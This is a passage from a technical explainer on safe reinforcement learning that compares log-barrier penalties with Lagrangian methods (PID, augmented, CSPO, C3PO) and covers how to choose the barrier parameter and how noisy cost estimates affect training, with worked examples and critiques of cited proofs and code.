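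A larger step for λ shortens the delay. Ignoring friction, the overshoot is λ*·√(policy step / λ step) and the period is 2π/√(policy step × λ step), so quadrupling the step for λ halves both. In the example, a step of 0.04 lowers the peak to about 4.6. Stooke and colleagues saw the oscillations shrink and then disappear as they increased the step, but the return also fell. At a step of 0.1, λ swung between extremes from one batch to the next, and the agent had little opportunity to learn from reward. According to Stooke and colleagues, the existing convergence proofs also rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, though this allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

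A barrier does not produce this cycle, because the change in cost depends only on the current cost. With small enough steps, the cost approaches its final value from one side and stops there. In the example, with the extended log barrier at τ = 20 and a policy step of 0.05, the cost climbs to 24.95 and never exceeds the limit.

The barrier needs the smaller step because its slope changes quickly near the limit. With a step of 1, a learner at a cost of 24.5 would jump to 25.4, where the slope of 20 would send it back to 6.4. Smaller steps also help the Lagrangian learner. Reducing its policy step to 0.05 while keeping the step for λ at 0.01 lowers the peak from 8.6 to about 2.2. A comparison that gives the two methods different step sizes may therefore credit the barrier with an improvement that comes from smaller steps.

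### Reacting sooner with PID control

Engineers usually cure a sluggish integral controller by adding a proportional term and a derivative term, which gives a PID controller. Stooke and colleagues apply the same cure to λ:

λ = max(0, K_P·g + K_I·I + K_D·rise)

I is the running sum of g, and the method keeps this sum at or above zero. The rise is the increase in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is essentially the plain Lagrangian update with K_I as its step size.

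The proportional term responds to the current violation before the sum builds up. In the spring equation, it adds K_P to the friction. With K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.18, the cost in the running example peaks at 3.7 units over the limit, then gradually returns to the limit without falling below it. With K_P = 1, the peak is about 1 unit over, but the excess then takes about 100 updates to shrink to a third of its size.

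However, if the integral I starts at zero, the total violation must be at least λ*/K_I, which is 100 here. When the cost settles at the limit, g and the rise are both zero, so K_I·I alone has to equal λ*, and the integral can only grow that large by accumulating violations. The plain method accumulates about 370 because it exceeds the limit again in every cycle. Proportional control reduces the total to 100, and only a larger K_I or a better starting value for λ can reduce it further.

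Stooke and colleagues measured the same sum of violations on four tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. Proportional control lowered the sum on all four whenever K_I was below 0.1. On the task they examined most closely, proportional control also gave high returns at a level of violation that the plain method couldn't match at any K_I. Each point is an average of only four runs, but the improvement held over several orders of magnitude of K_I, which is useful because the right K_I for a new task isn't known in advance.

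The derivative term can raise λ before the cost reaches the limit, so Lagrangian methods are not always purely remedial. Suppose that K_P = 0.1, K_D = 0.5, the integral term I is zero and the cost is rising by 1 per batch. The derivative term adds 0.5 and the proportional term subtracts 0.1 for each unit of slack, so λ becomes positive once the slack drops below 5. In the experiments, derivative control removed the overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit. But the derivative term depends on how fast the cost is rising, so it is almost zero when a policy's cost rises slowly towards the limit. A barrier still pushes such a policy back, because its penalty depends on how close the cost is to the limit.

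#### Where PID control has trouble

The running sum can become very large if training starts far over the limit. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) reports this for tight limits and unsafe starting policies, and replaces the sum with a weighted average of past violations. The average stays bounded, but once training settles it equals the current violation, so both terms are zero when the cost is at the limit. Holding λ at a positive value λ* therefore requires a permanent violation of λ*/(K_P + K_I). Capping the running sum at a high value instead would avoid this.

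Tuning is harder with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control on a task with more than one cost and found that only a narrow range of settings, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. The robustness that Stooke and colleagues found with a single constraint may not carry over to tasks with several.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the combined effect of everything else that changes the cost and compensates for it. The controller reduced oscillation in simulation, and its formula includes the classic and PID updates as special cases. The paper also indicates that delay was still enough of a problem in 2026 to justify a more complicated controller.

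Larger rewards can outweigh the extended barrier's penalty for exceeding the limit, and they also slow the Lagrangian method. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, a learner that starts at λ = 0 has to accumulate ten times as much violation before λ is high enough. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. With this correction, training on a simple navigation task went almost identically with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The same correction might make τ easier to choose for a barrier, but they didn't try it.

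### Adding a quadratic term

The augmented Lagrangian is an older remedy, from general optimisation. It combines λ with a quadratic penalty, which gives a slope of

max(0, λ + ρ·g)

where ρ is a positive constant. Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), published in 2023, brought the idea to PPO. The experiments in *CSPO* run APPO with a penalty factor of 0.2.

With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the penalty's slope is zero at slacks above 5, then rises to 0.5 at a slack of 2.5, 1 at the limit and 2 at five units over. Like a barrier, the penalty acts inside the limit and steepens as the slack shrinks. It starts to act at a slack of λ/ρ, as *CSPO* points out, so the width of this zone changes with λ. The slope at the limit is λ. Once λ has reached λ*, the learner settles exactly at the limit, whereas a learner with a smooth barrier leaves some slack unused.

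The augmented Lagrangian still gives no protection on the first approach if λ starts at zero, because the zone then has no width. However, it reacts faster after the crossing. If the step size for λ stays at 0.01 in the running example, the quadratic term lowers the peak from 8.6 to about 3.4. The standard version also uses ρ as the step size for λ, and *CSPO* warns that this can make λ grow too aggressively and start oscillating again. ρ then needs tuning for each task, as τ does.

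*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same remedy to a harder problem, in which a neural network produces a separate λ for each state. The paper describes oscillation as widely recognised even with a single multiplier, and argues that the network makes it worse. The quadratic term gives immediate feedback while the network is still adjusting λ.

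### Adjusting the correction to the steepness of the cost

*CSPO* proposes Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization and motivates it with criticisms of both families. Penalty methods need a carefully tuned and often large constant, and IPO in particular needs a feasible start and gives up some return. Lagrangian methods react late, so they are unsafe while λ is small and too cautious once it has grown. Neither family accounts for how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy's parameters.

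The correction follows from a short calculation. Suppose the cost is over the limit by g, and its gradient with respect to the parameters has length G. To first order, the smallest parameter change that removes a fraction α of the violation has length αg/G. A steep cost therefore calls for a short step and a flat one for a long step. The method adds a quadratic penalty whose gradient has this effect, so that the effective multiplier over the limit becomes

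λ + α·g/G²

and inside the limit it is just λ.

Dividing by G² prevents overcorrection. If G is 2, α is 0.85 and the step size is 1, a correction of α·g without the division would lower the cost by 3.4 times the violation and send the policy far below the limit. With the division, the correction removes 85% of the violation. In the running example G is 1, so the correction is a proportional term that acts only when the cost is over the limit. With α = 0.3, it lowers the peak from 8.6 to about 2.6.

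This correction is zero for feasible policies, so it leaves the constrained optimum unchanged. It acts only after a violation and is meant to end it quickly. A barrier is meant to prevent violations, but it leaves some slack in the constraint.

Anyone reimplementing the method should check a discrepancy between the paper's constraint, which contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), and the pseudocode that computes G, which omits it. If the program also omits the factor, then with γ = 0.99 the weight 1/G² is 10,000 times as large as in the derivation, before the method clips and smooths it.

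The experiments measured how many epochs each method took to return to the limit after a breach, where an epoch is 20,000 steps of experience. The table gives averages over five runs on four of the nine tasks.

| Task | Plain Lagrangian (PPO) | PID Lagrangian | APPO | *CSPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| CarButton (navigation) | 11.8 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
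| Ant (speed limit) | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

PID control recovered faster than the plain method on seven of the nine tasks. The new method was fastest on six tasks, and APPO on the other three. These improvements are fairly large for small changes to the algorithm, and they support the diagnosis that delay is the main problem.

Faster recovery doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations. On Hopper, APPO recovered in 3.0 epochs and the plain method in 20.7, but APPO averaged 129 violations and the plain method 83. The recovery figures show that several remedies for delay work, but they include no barrier method, so we can't tell from them whether a barrier would have done better.

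The same experiments varied the starting value and step size of λ, and the plain method was sensitive to both. A large starting λ often made it overly cautious, while a small one could lead to long violations or oscillation. The new method gave similar final results for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but starting at 0.1 still led to lower returns and left slack in the constraint.

### The claim of an ever-growing advantage

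Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the barrier. They state in a proposition that, for any starting policy and any number of updates T, the cumulative violation of Proactive CPO is lower than a Lagrangian method's by at least a positive gap, which grows without bound as T increases.

The gap in cumulative violation between a Lagrangian method and Proactive CPO can't grow without bound on every task. Cumulative violation is never negative, so the gap can't be larger than the Lagrangian method's total. A Lagrangian method whose oscillations die out can have a finite total, such as the 370 or so in the running example. On a task where no policy can exceed the limit, both totals are zero, so there is no gap.

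The proof compares lower bounds on how much Proactive CPO and a Lagrangian method each improve their own objectives in one update. The argument is that Proactive CPO has the higher bound, so its next policy must have a lower cost by at least the difference between the bounds. This doesn't follow, because the method with the smaller guaranteed improvement may still improve more. The two methods also have different objectives, each mixing reward with penalty, so a larger improvement may come from higher reward and doesn't imply a lower cost.

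The comparison of the bounds also depends on an algebra mistake. For policies on the straight part of the barrier, equation 61 in the appendix contains the term −τ·m·d, where m is the number of constraints and d is the limit. Equation 62 is meant to simplify equation 61, but it drops τ from this term and from the related cost terms. With one constraint, a limit of 25 and the default τ of 20, the term changes from −500 to −25.

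The Lagrangian bound includes τ because the proof sets λ to τ, the value that minimizes the bound. Most of the apparent advantage therefore comes from omitting τ from the other bound. With τ restored, the large terms cancel, leaving a positive cost term minus the largest possible exploration bonus. The sign of this difference depends on which term is larger. If λ is 1 instead of 20, the order reverses and the Lagrangian method has the higher bound. The conference version by Yang and colleagues keeps the proposition and the bound without τ, and puts the proof in an online appendix.

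A weaker claim holds in the running example. With exact cost measurements, small steps, a feasible start and τ above λ*, the barrier learner never violates the limit, while a plain Lagrangian learner that starts at λ = 0 accumulates violations of at least λ*/K. This advantage is finite, and nearly all of it comes from early in training. A stronger claim about noisy training with neural networks would need experimental evidence.

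### Conditions that favour each penalty

A barrier is the better choice when violations during training do real harm and the designer already has a policy that meets the limit, such as a cautious starting controller for a physical robot. The designer must also be able to take small steps, measure the cost with an error that is small relative to the slack, and set τ above any plausible λ*. Unlike a plain Lagrangian method, a barrier then gives the learner some protection the first time it approaches the limit.

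A Lagrangian method is the better choice when training happens in a simulator and only the final policy matters. Like the extended barrier, it can start from a policy that violates the limit, but it doesn't need an upper bound on λ* beforehand, because λ keeps rising until the violations stop. If training settles, the final policy also uses the whole cost allowance.

Anyone who chooses a Lagrangian method should probably not use the plain version, because proportional control and the quadratic term are easy to add and reduce the delay without moving the optimum. If early violations are also a concern, it is worth adding the derivative term and starting λ at a value from an earlier run on a similar task.

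Training against a stricter limit than the real one is a cruder solution. In the running example, a plain Lagrangian learner with a training limit of 16 would still peak at a cost of about 26, just over the real limit of 25, and would then settle at a return of 40, compared with 49.95 for the barrier. A safety margin large enough to absorb the oscillation can therefore reduce the return far more than the slack left by a barrier does, so it makes sense to damp the oscillation before choosing the margin.

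## Setting how strong the barrier is

With a small barrier parameter τ, the barrier affects the learner even far from the limit and leaves a wide margin at the end, while with a large τ it has little effect until very little slack remains. The extended barrier behaves the same way as long as its cap exceeds λ*.

### How much return the barrier gives up

A learner with a plain log barrier stops where the barrier's slope, 1/(τs), equals λ*, at a slack of about

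s = 1/(τλ*)

Each unit of unused slack lowers return by about λ*, so the total loss is about λ* × 1/(τλ*) = 1/τ, which doesn't depend on λ*. The learner stays closer to the limit on tasks where extra cost raises return more, but the return it gives up is about the same across tasks.

In the running example, with a return of 10√c and a limit of 25, the exact stopping point solves 5/√c = 1/(τ(25 − c)).

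| τ | Final cost | Slack | Return | Return given up | 1/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.8 | 8.2 | 41.0 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 0.98 | 49.0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 20 | 24.95 | 0.05 | 49.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The formula predicts a slack of 10 at τ = 0.1, but the actual slack is smaller because the return curve is steeper that far below the limit. The loss never exceeds 1/τ in the table. With m constraints, the bound is m/τ.

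### When the m/τ bound holds

Liu and colleagues prove the bound for IPO. Let π_τ be the policy at which training with the barrier stops, and s_i its slack on constraint i. If each multiplier equals the barrier's slope at that point, λ_i = 1/(τs_i), then every product λ_i·s_i equals 1/τ. The gradient of the barrier objective is zero at π_τ, so the gradient of the Lagrangian R − Σλ_i·g_i is also zero there.

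Now suppose that π_τ also maximises this Lagrangian. Then the best feasible policy π* can't have a higher Lagrangian value than π_τ. The Lagrangian value of π* is at least R(π*), because its constraint values are zero or negative. Together these give

R(π*) ≤ R(π_τ) + Σλ_i·s_i = R(π_τ) + m/τ

The gradient can be zero at a local maximum or a saddle point as well as at the global maximum. A zero gradient does guarantee a global maximum if the learner can choose state-action frequencies directly, meaning how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Return and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, so the barrier problem is concave and has no inferior local maxima. A neural network's parameters affect the frequencies in a complicated way, so the problem may have poor local maxima in that case.

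Liu and colleagues treat the point where the gradient is zero as the optimum of the Lagrangian without discussing this. Their theorem also concerns PPO's clipped objective, not the return itself, so it doesn't directly bound the return lost over a whole training run. Yang and colleagues also treat the zero-gradient point as the optimum to get m/τ for the extended barrier, plus a term for their exploration bonus.

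The slack formula only requires the gradient to be zero. At any such point, the slack equals 1/τ divided by the local rate at which return increases with cost, even if the policy is poor. A final slack of the expected size is therefore not evidence that the return is close to the best possible.

#### A bound for parameterised policies

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, derive a bound that applies to policies with parameters. For one constraint and rewards between 0 and 1, it can be written as

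return given up ≤ 1/τ + √ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/(τs)) + K × (length of the barrier gradient)

Here ε measures how poorly the available policies represent the improvements the learner needs, and K grows as the policy explores less. The last term disappears once training has settled. The middle term contains the implicit multiplier 1/(τs), so a poor policy class does more damage where that multiplier is large.

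Suppose ε is 0.0001, γ is 0.99 and the implicit multiplier is 1. The middle term is 0.01 × 100 × 2 = 2, whatever τ is. Raising τ from 1 to 20 lowers the first term by only 0.95, so beyond some point a larger network may help more than a larger τ.

The bound holds only if the policy keeps exploring. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Gaussian policies, which are common in robotics, meet this condition, but the softmax policies used for discrete actions stop meeting it as they become deterministic.

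They also prove that, with one constraint and a large enough τ, the slack at any stationary point is at least ℓ/(τL). L limits how steeply return and cost can change with the parameters, and ℓ is the rate at which some parameter change can always restore slack near the limit. The return gained per unit of added cost near the limit can't exceed L/ℓ, so this bound is a worst-case version of 1/(τλ*). If no such ℓ exists, the slack can shrink roughly like e^(−τ), which is about two billionths at τ = 20.

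#### How the solution moves with τ

In *Analysis of Approximate Linear Programming Solution to Markov Decision Problem*, Lee, Yang and Park (2026) prove for a related problem that the barrier's error doesn't vanish at any finite τ, which an upper bound alone can't establish. They write an ordinary decision problem without a cost limit as a linear program. Its inequalities require the value of each action to be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted value of any next action. They put a log barrier on every inequality and show that the largest error in the action values lies between two fixed multiples of 1/τ.

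Lee and colleagues construct two policies from the solution. If every inequality has a weight of 1, one of these policies loses at most 1/τ per inequality. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 inequalities, so the loss is at most 160/τ, which is again m/τ. They caution that these results hold for tables of values and do not carry over directly to neural networks.

### What a large τ costs in training

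If 1/τ were the whole story, the designer would simply choose an enormous τ. The drawback is the small step that the barrier then needs. Per unit of cost, its slope changes by 1/(τs²), which at the final slack of 1/(τλ*) comes to τλ*². Gradient ascent is stable only if the step size times this curvature is below 2, so the largest stable step is about

2/(τλ*²)

In the running example, the stable step is 0.1 at τ = 20. The exact value is about 1.9 at τ = 1 and about 11 at τ = 0.1, where the simple formula overestimates it because the slack is so wide. With a larger step, the cost keeps jumping across the stopping point, and above about twice the stable step, a single update can push the cost over the limit.

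Liu and colleagues likewise observed that a larger τ can give a higher return and a higher cost but slower convergence. They also keep τ fixed for a task when they change the cost limit. This is reasonable for the lost return, which stays near 1/τ, but the largest stable step depends on λ*². If the limit in the example falls from 25 to 4, λ* rises from 1 to 2.5, and the largest stable step at τ = 20 falls from 0.1 to 0.016. A τ that trains smoothly under a loose limit may therefore be unstable under a tight one.

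Trust-region methods can also easily step past the stopping point when they are near it. The update rule in Proactive CPO divides by a measure of the gradient's size, so every update moves the policy about as far as the trust region allows, however small the gradient has become. The line search in the pseudocode checks only the KL divergence, so it doesn't reject a step for passing the stopping point. A smaller trust region may help more than a different τ.

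Ni and Kamgarpour use LB-SGD, a log-barrier method from earlier optimisation work, to shorten the step automatically as the slack shrinks. Before each update, the method makes a low estimate of the slack and a high estimate of how fast the constraint changes in the update direction. From these it computes a curvature, with the barrier's contribution multiplied by eight, and caps the step at the reciprocal of that curvature. In the running example at τ = 20, the step near the stopping point would be about 0.006, a sixteenth of the stability limit.

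In a small grid world, IPO stayed feasible throughout training after its fixed step was tuned by hand, and LB-SGD did so without tuning. However, LB-SGD's guarantee can require many samples. The worst-case bound on the number of updates grows as τ², and the bound on samples per update grows as τ⁴, so doubling τ multiplies the bound on total samples by 64. Ordinary training runs may scale much better.

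### Why the right τ depends on units

τ is measured in units of one over reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten and keeps τ the same, the barrier becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward, and the final slack shrinks to about a tenth. Dividing τ by ten restores the original behaviour.

Changing the units of cost doesn't change the best policy under the plain barrier, because multiplying the costs and the limit by k only adds the constant log(k) to log(s). It can change the best policy under the extended barrier, whose cap is a slope per unit of cost. If the designer divides all costs by the limit of 25, λ* in the example becomes 25, which exceeds a cap of 20, and the learner settles at about 39 speeding steps.

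The per-step reward term in Proactive CPO has the same effect as smaller rewards. At γ = 0.99, the default τ = 20 acts like τ = 0.2 in the table above, so the learner in the running example would lose 4.8 units of return instead of the 0.05 expected for τ = 20.

### Searching for τ, fixing it or raising it

The designer can use the m/τ bound to choose a starting value for τ. If there is one constraint and the designer is willing to lose one unit of the objective, τ = 1 should be enough. To lose at most 0.1 with two constraints, τ has to be 20. The designer then checks whether training is stable at that value and, if it isn't, accepts a smaller τ or a smaller step.

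#### Binary search

Liu and colleagues choose τ by training repeatedly with different values. Return and cost both tend to rise with τ, so they can start with a large value and use binary search to find one that gives a high return within the cost limit. A search starting from N takes about log₂(N) training runs, or ten for N = 1,024.

In theory, the plain barrier keeps its optimum within the limit at every τ, so no value should be too large. When a run ends over the limit, the cause is the step size or an inaccurate cost estimate. The search therefore finds the largest τ that works with the rest of the training setup, and changing the batch size or learning rate later may mean repeating the search.

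Liu and colleagues usually start τ at the largest discounted return, which has the wrong units. If all rewards grow tenfold, τ should fall tenfold, but this rule raises it tenfold. The error does little harm in a simulator, where the search over τ can correct it, but it makes the first attempts the least cautious. On a physical robot, it would be safer to start with a small τ and double it until the return stops improving.

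#### A fixed value

Yang and colleagues use τ = 20 on all their tasks. The same value can work on several tasks if the rewards have similar scales. Their four speed-limited robots earned average returns between about 1,340 and 3,750 in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, or roughly 1.3 to 3.8 per step if the episodes ran to the end. A loss of 1/τ = 0.05 per step would then be 1% to 4% of the return. If the rewards were a hundred times smaller, the same τ would allow the barrier to outweigh them.

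#### A schedule

Interior-point methods in optimisation usually start with a small τ and raise it in stages. In the running example, the best cost moves from 16.8 to 24.0 to 24.95 as τ rises from 0.1 to 1 to 20. This route through the feasible region is called the central path. Each stage starts from the previous stage's policy, so the learner approaches the limit gradually and ends with almost no slack.

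The step size has to fall as τ rises. In the example, a step of 10 works at τ = 0.1. If τ then rose to 20 and the step stayed the same, the next update would raise the cost from 16.8 to about 28.9, well over the limit. Doubling τ and halving the step at each stage avoids this.

In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) get the effect of a schedule without changing τ. Their method, C3PO, builds on their earlier paper, *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), which moves the barrier from the objective into the trust region. There the barrier limits how much of the remaining slack one update may use, but does not push an unchanging policy away from the constraint limit. In the 2024 paper, they claim that the idealised version, with infinitely small steps, converges to the best safe policy, whereas an ordinary barrier leaves a bias.

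C3PO approximates this with a ReLU penalty whose corner moves. If the current slack b is positive, the penalty is

κ·max(0, A − w·b)

where A is the estimated increase in cost under the new policy and w is 0.05 in the experiments. Each update can therefore use 5% of the remaining slack without penalty. A learner that starts with a slack of 25 and always uses its full allowance has a slack of 1 after about 63 updates and 0.05 after about 121. If the policy is over the limit, C3PO uses the same penalty as P3O, and with w = 1 the two methods are identical everywhere.

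As long as there is positive slack, the next update may still add some cost, so the penalty doesn't hold the learner permanently below the limit as a fixed barrier does. The penalty's strength, κ, must still be large enough compared with the relevant Lagrange multiplier, but it no longer determines the final slack. Milosevic and colleagues give κ as 30 and describe a linear schedule for it.

### How cautious barriers are in experiments

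The clearest example of a barrier leaving slack below the limit is Point-Gather, a task in which a simulated agent moves around a square containing two apples and eight bombs. The agent earns reward for apples, and the constraint limits the average number of bombs it collects. Liu and colleagues set a loose limit of 1, which even the untrained policy met, with about 0.8 bombs. IPO ended near 0.25 bombs, while Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the trust-region method of Achiam and colleagues, ended near 1. Both earned almost the same reward as their unconstrained versions.

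The slack formula explains why IPO lost almost no reward by keeping its cost further below the limit. Additional bombs bring almost no reward, so λ* is close to zero and the barrier can push the cost far below the limit with little loss of reward. CPO treats all feasible policies alike, so nothing in it favors 0.25 bombs over 1. Its cost probably rose as a side effect of its search for apples. Liu and colleagues conclude instead that CPO always tries to push its cost up to the limit, but CPO contains no term that rewards cost. IPO is also based on PPO and CPO on TRPO, so the barrier may not account for the whole difference.

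Whether 0.25 bombs is better than 1 depends on what the limit means. The barrier's push toward fewer bombs is useful if every bomb does harm and the limit is only the most that the designer will tolerate. If bombs below the limit are harmless, the push has no value, though here it also had almost no downside.

Yang and colleagues tested four values of τ in Proactive CPO on their speed-limited robots and left the other settings unchanged. They trained Hopper and Walker for 10 million steps and Ant and HalfCheetah for 30 million. Return and cost both rose with τ, as the slack formula predicts. They describe the method as largely insensitive to τ, although the harder robots were more sensitive. They also report that even the smallest value reached the desired return. The results appear only as curves, so it is hard to tell how much return was lost for each unit of slack.

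C3PO often left slack, though in theory it should leave none. Milosevic and colleagues trained it for 10 million steps with a limit of 25. The table compares its average over five runs with that of a plain Lagrangian version of PPO.

| Task | C3PO return | C3PO cost | Lagrangian return | Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | 3,033 | 23.2 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | 5,814 | 12.7 |
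| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | 240 | 38.8 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 9.4 | 22.5 |

On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, C3PO left a lot of slack below the cost limit and earned less return than a Lagrangian method that also met the limit. The 5% rule alone is unlikely to explain this, since it allows most of the slack to disappear within a hundred updates. Noisy cost estimates or a local optimum may have kept the policies from improving. C3PO did far better on Hopper, and on PointGoal it earned more return but exceeded the limit.

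These results give some support to a receding barrier, but they don't show that it beats a well-chosen constant τ. Milosevic and colleagues describe two penalty-based baselines, P3O and P2BPO, and neither is a log barrier of fixed strength. P2BPO has no coefficient for adjusting the penalty's strength, and they suspect this is why its final cost was so high that they left it out of a summary plot.

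### Early caution and final slack in the learning curves

A small τ can reduce the return in two ways, which need different remedies. It leaves slack in the constraint at the end of training, as the formula predicts. It can also keep the learner away from high-cost behaviour early in training, when the learner may need data from that behaviour to discover how to earn reward.

In the running example, early caution hardly matters. At a cost of 1, another unit of cost adds 5 units of return, and the barrier subtracts only 0.42 even with τ = 0.1. But suppose that return stays flat until the cost reaches 10, perhaps because a robot has to stumble at speed before it can run. Below 10, only the barrier affects the direction of the update, and it pushes the cost down. At a cost of 5, the barrier's slope is 0.5 with τ = 0.1 and 0.0025 with τ = 20. Random variation between updates could still carry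 the policy past a cost of 10 with τ = 20, but probably not with τ = 0.1. The four-legged robot that never learned to earn reward under a fixed penalty weight of 5 may have had the same problem.

A schedule that starts with a small τ makes this worse, because the barrier is strongest when the learner has the least experience. Raising τ later may not help if the policy has already settled at zero cost, where the return is flat.

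Milosevic and colleagues argue the opposite, that a learner which reaches the limit too early is more likely to end in a poor local optimum. Near the limit it can only move along a curved boundary, while further inside it can move in any direction. They report learning curves for some tasks where satisfying the constraint early went with a higher final return, but they describe these examples as hand-picked. Both effects are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on whether the learner has to pass through policies with high constraint cost and low reward to reach good ones.

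Learning curves can help to tell the two problems apart:

- **Temporary early caution:** cost and return both rise slowly at first, then catch up with those of a run with a larger τ.
- **Final slack:** cost levels off below the limit, and return levels off with it. Further training at the same τ changes nothing.
- **Lasting harm from early caution:** the curves also level off, but at a much lower return than the slack can explain.

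The last two can look alike because both produce flat curves under the limit. Continuing training from the final policy with τ doubled and the step size halved can distinguish them with little extra compute. If slack was the problem, the cost should rise until the slack is about half as large, and the return should rise by about 1/(2τ) in the units of the objective. If cost and return barely move, the policy is probably stuck, and a new run with a larger τ from the start is more likely to help than further adjustment at the end.

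## Handling noisy cost estimates and policies that start over the limit

The examples so far used the exact slack, but in practice the learner estimates it from a batch of episodes, about ten per update in Proactive CPO, and the barrier's slope depends on that estimate. If the cost of one episode has a standard deviation of 40, for example, the average of ten has a standard error of 40/√10, or about 12.6. With τ = 20 and λ* = 1, the learner should settle at a slack of 0.05, which is about 250 times smaller than this error.

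Larger batches reduce the noise in cost estimates only slowly. According to OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the library's benchmark uses 20,000 steps per update by default and 2,048 for short runs. With 1,000-step episodes, the default gives 20 complete episodes and a standard error of 8.9, while the short-run setting gives two complete episodes and a standard error of 28.

### What noise does to the slope

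The slope is 1/(τs), so underestimating the slack s changes the slope more than overestimating s by the same amount. Suppose the true slack is 10 and the estimate from a batch is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The average slope is then a third higher than the correct one. If the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 19, the average slope is more than five times the correct one.

*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) analyses this error. The barrier's gradient is a noisy cost gradient divided by a noisy slack. This ratio is biased even if both estimates are unbiased, and it can occasionally be very large. To first order, an error e in the slack changes the slope by e/(τs²), so the tolerable error is proportional to the square of the slack. Since the standard error falls only with the square root of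 the number of episodes, halving the slack requires sixteen times as many episodes to keep the slope equally accurate. With the standard deviation of 40, keeping the slope at τ = 20 accurate to 0.01 takes 2,500 episodes at a slack of 2 and 40,000 at a slack of 1.

The bigger problem is that a feasible policy can appear to be over the limit. Evaluating the plain logarithm there usually returns "not a number", which can spread to every parameter of the network. If the program uses the slope 1/(τs) directly, the slope is negative, so the program rewards cost instead of penalising it.

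The extended barrier avoids both failures, but noisy cost estimates can make its average slope far too steep. Yang and colleagues' Hopper policy finished at an average cost of 239.5 under a limit of 250, a slack of 10.5. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 12.6, about one batch in five would give a cost estimate over the limit. The learner would apply a slope of 20 in those batches, although the correct slope at τ = 20 is 0.005. The average slope across all batches would be about 4, more than 800 times too high.

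Averaged over many small updates, the extended barrier's slope is roughly τ times the probability of measuring a violation. In the running example (a return of 10√c and a limit of 25), the same noise makes the learner settle at a cost of about 8 and a return of about 28 with τ = 20, and at a cost of about 24.2 and a return of 49 with τ = 2. A larger τ leaves far more slack here because τ also caps the slope, whereas without noise it leaves less. Real noise would probably shrink as the cost fell, so the loss of return might be smaller.

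A Lagrange multiplier is much less sensitive to a single bad batch. With a step size of 0.01, an error of 12.6 changes λ by only 0.126, and positive and negative errors tend to cancel over time.

Liu and colleagues describe IPO as robust in stochastic environments. They added normal noise with variances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 to the outcomes of actions that range from −1 to 1, and IPO still found a satisfactory policy at 0.5. But this noise changes the true cost as well as how much the cost varies between episodes, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a poor slack estimate.

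### How OmniSafe caps the penalty

The IPO code in OmniSafe never takes a logarithm. It computes the slope directly:

penalty = κ/(d − C + 10⁻⁸)

Here C is the logged average cost per episode, d is the limit, and κ is a constant that plays the part of 1/τ. If the result is negative or larger than a setting called penalty_max, the code uses penalty_max instead. It then gives each action the combined advantage

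(reward advantage − penalty × cost advantage)/(1 + penalty)

With κ = 0.05 and penalty_max = 20, the slopes match those of the extended barrier at τ = 20. But the cap is now a separate setting, so the designer can lower it to reduce the overreaction to noise without changing the slope further inside the limit. The cap still has to exceed λ*. Dividing by 1 + penalty leaves the balance between reward and cost unchanged and keeps the combined advantage from becoming very large.

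The code takes C from finished episodes, so the penalty doesn't grow as an update moves the policy towards the limit. PPO's clipping, rather than the barrier, restrains the update. In effect, the code is a Lagrangian method that recalculates λ from the latest slack.

The formula in OmniSafe's *Penalty Function Algorithms* multiplies κ by the cost, while the code multiplies it by the cost advantage. The formula also leaves out the code's cap. An implementation based only on the formula would lack the line that handles violations.

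### Starting from a policy that violates the limit

A robot that can't yet run rarely breaks a speed limit, so it usually starts training well under it. In other tasks, the untrained policy can start over the limit. In Point-Gather, Liu and colleagues' untrained policy collected about 0.8 bombs per episode, while the limit in their main experiment was 0.1. Their barrier is undefined for such a policy, their m/τ bound assumes strict feasibility, and their pseudocode has no step for this case. They still report good results on the task, so their code presumably handled violations in a way the paper doesn't describe.

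The safest remedy is to start from a policy that already meets the limit, such as a cautious controller. Only this preserves the theoretical guarantees for training, but the designer has to find such a policy and check it. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, the check needs about 350 episodes to distinguish a slack of 5 from zero with 99% confidence. On a physical robot, those episodes also carry some risk.

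A cap or a straight-line extension lets training start anywhere. The learner continues to optimize reward while returning to the limit, so it may retain useful behaviour. The drawback is again that the cap must exceed λ*.

A recovery phase ignores reward and only lowers cost until the policy is feasible again. It doesn't depend on λ*, but the policy may lose skills it has learned, such as how to make a robot run. *CSPO* proposes measuring this loss by reward preservation, the amount of reward a method retains during recovery.

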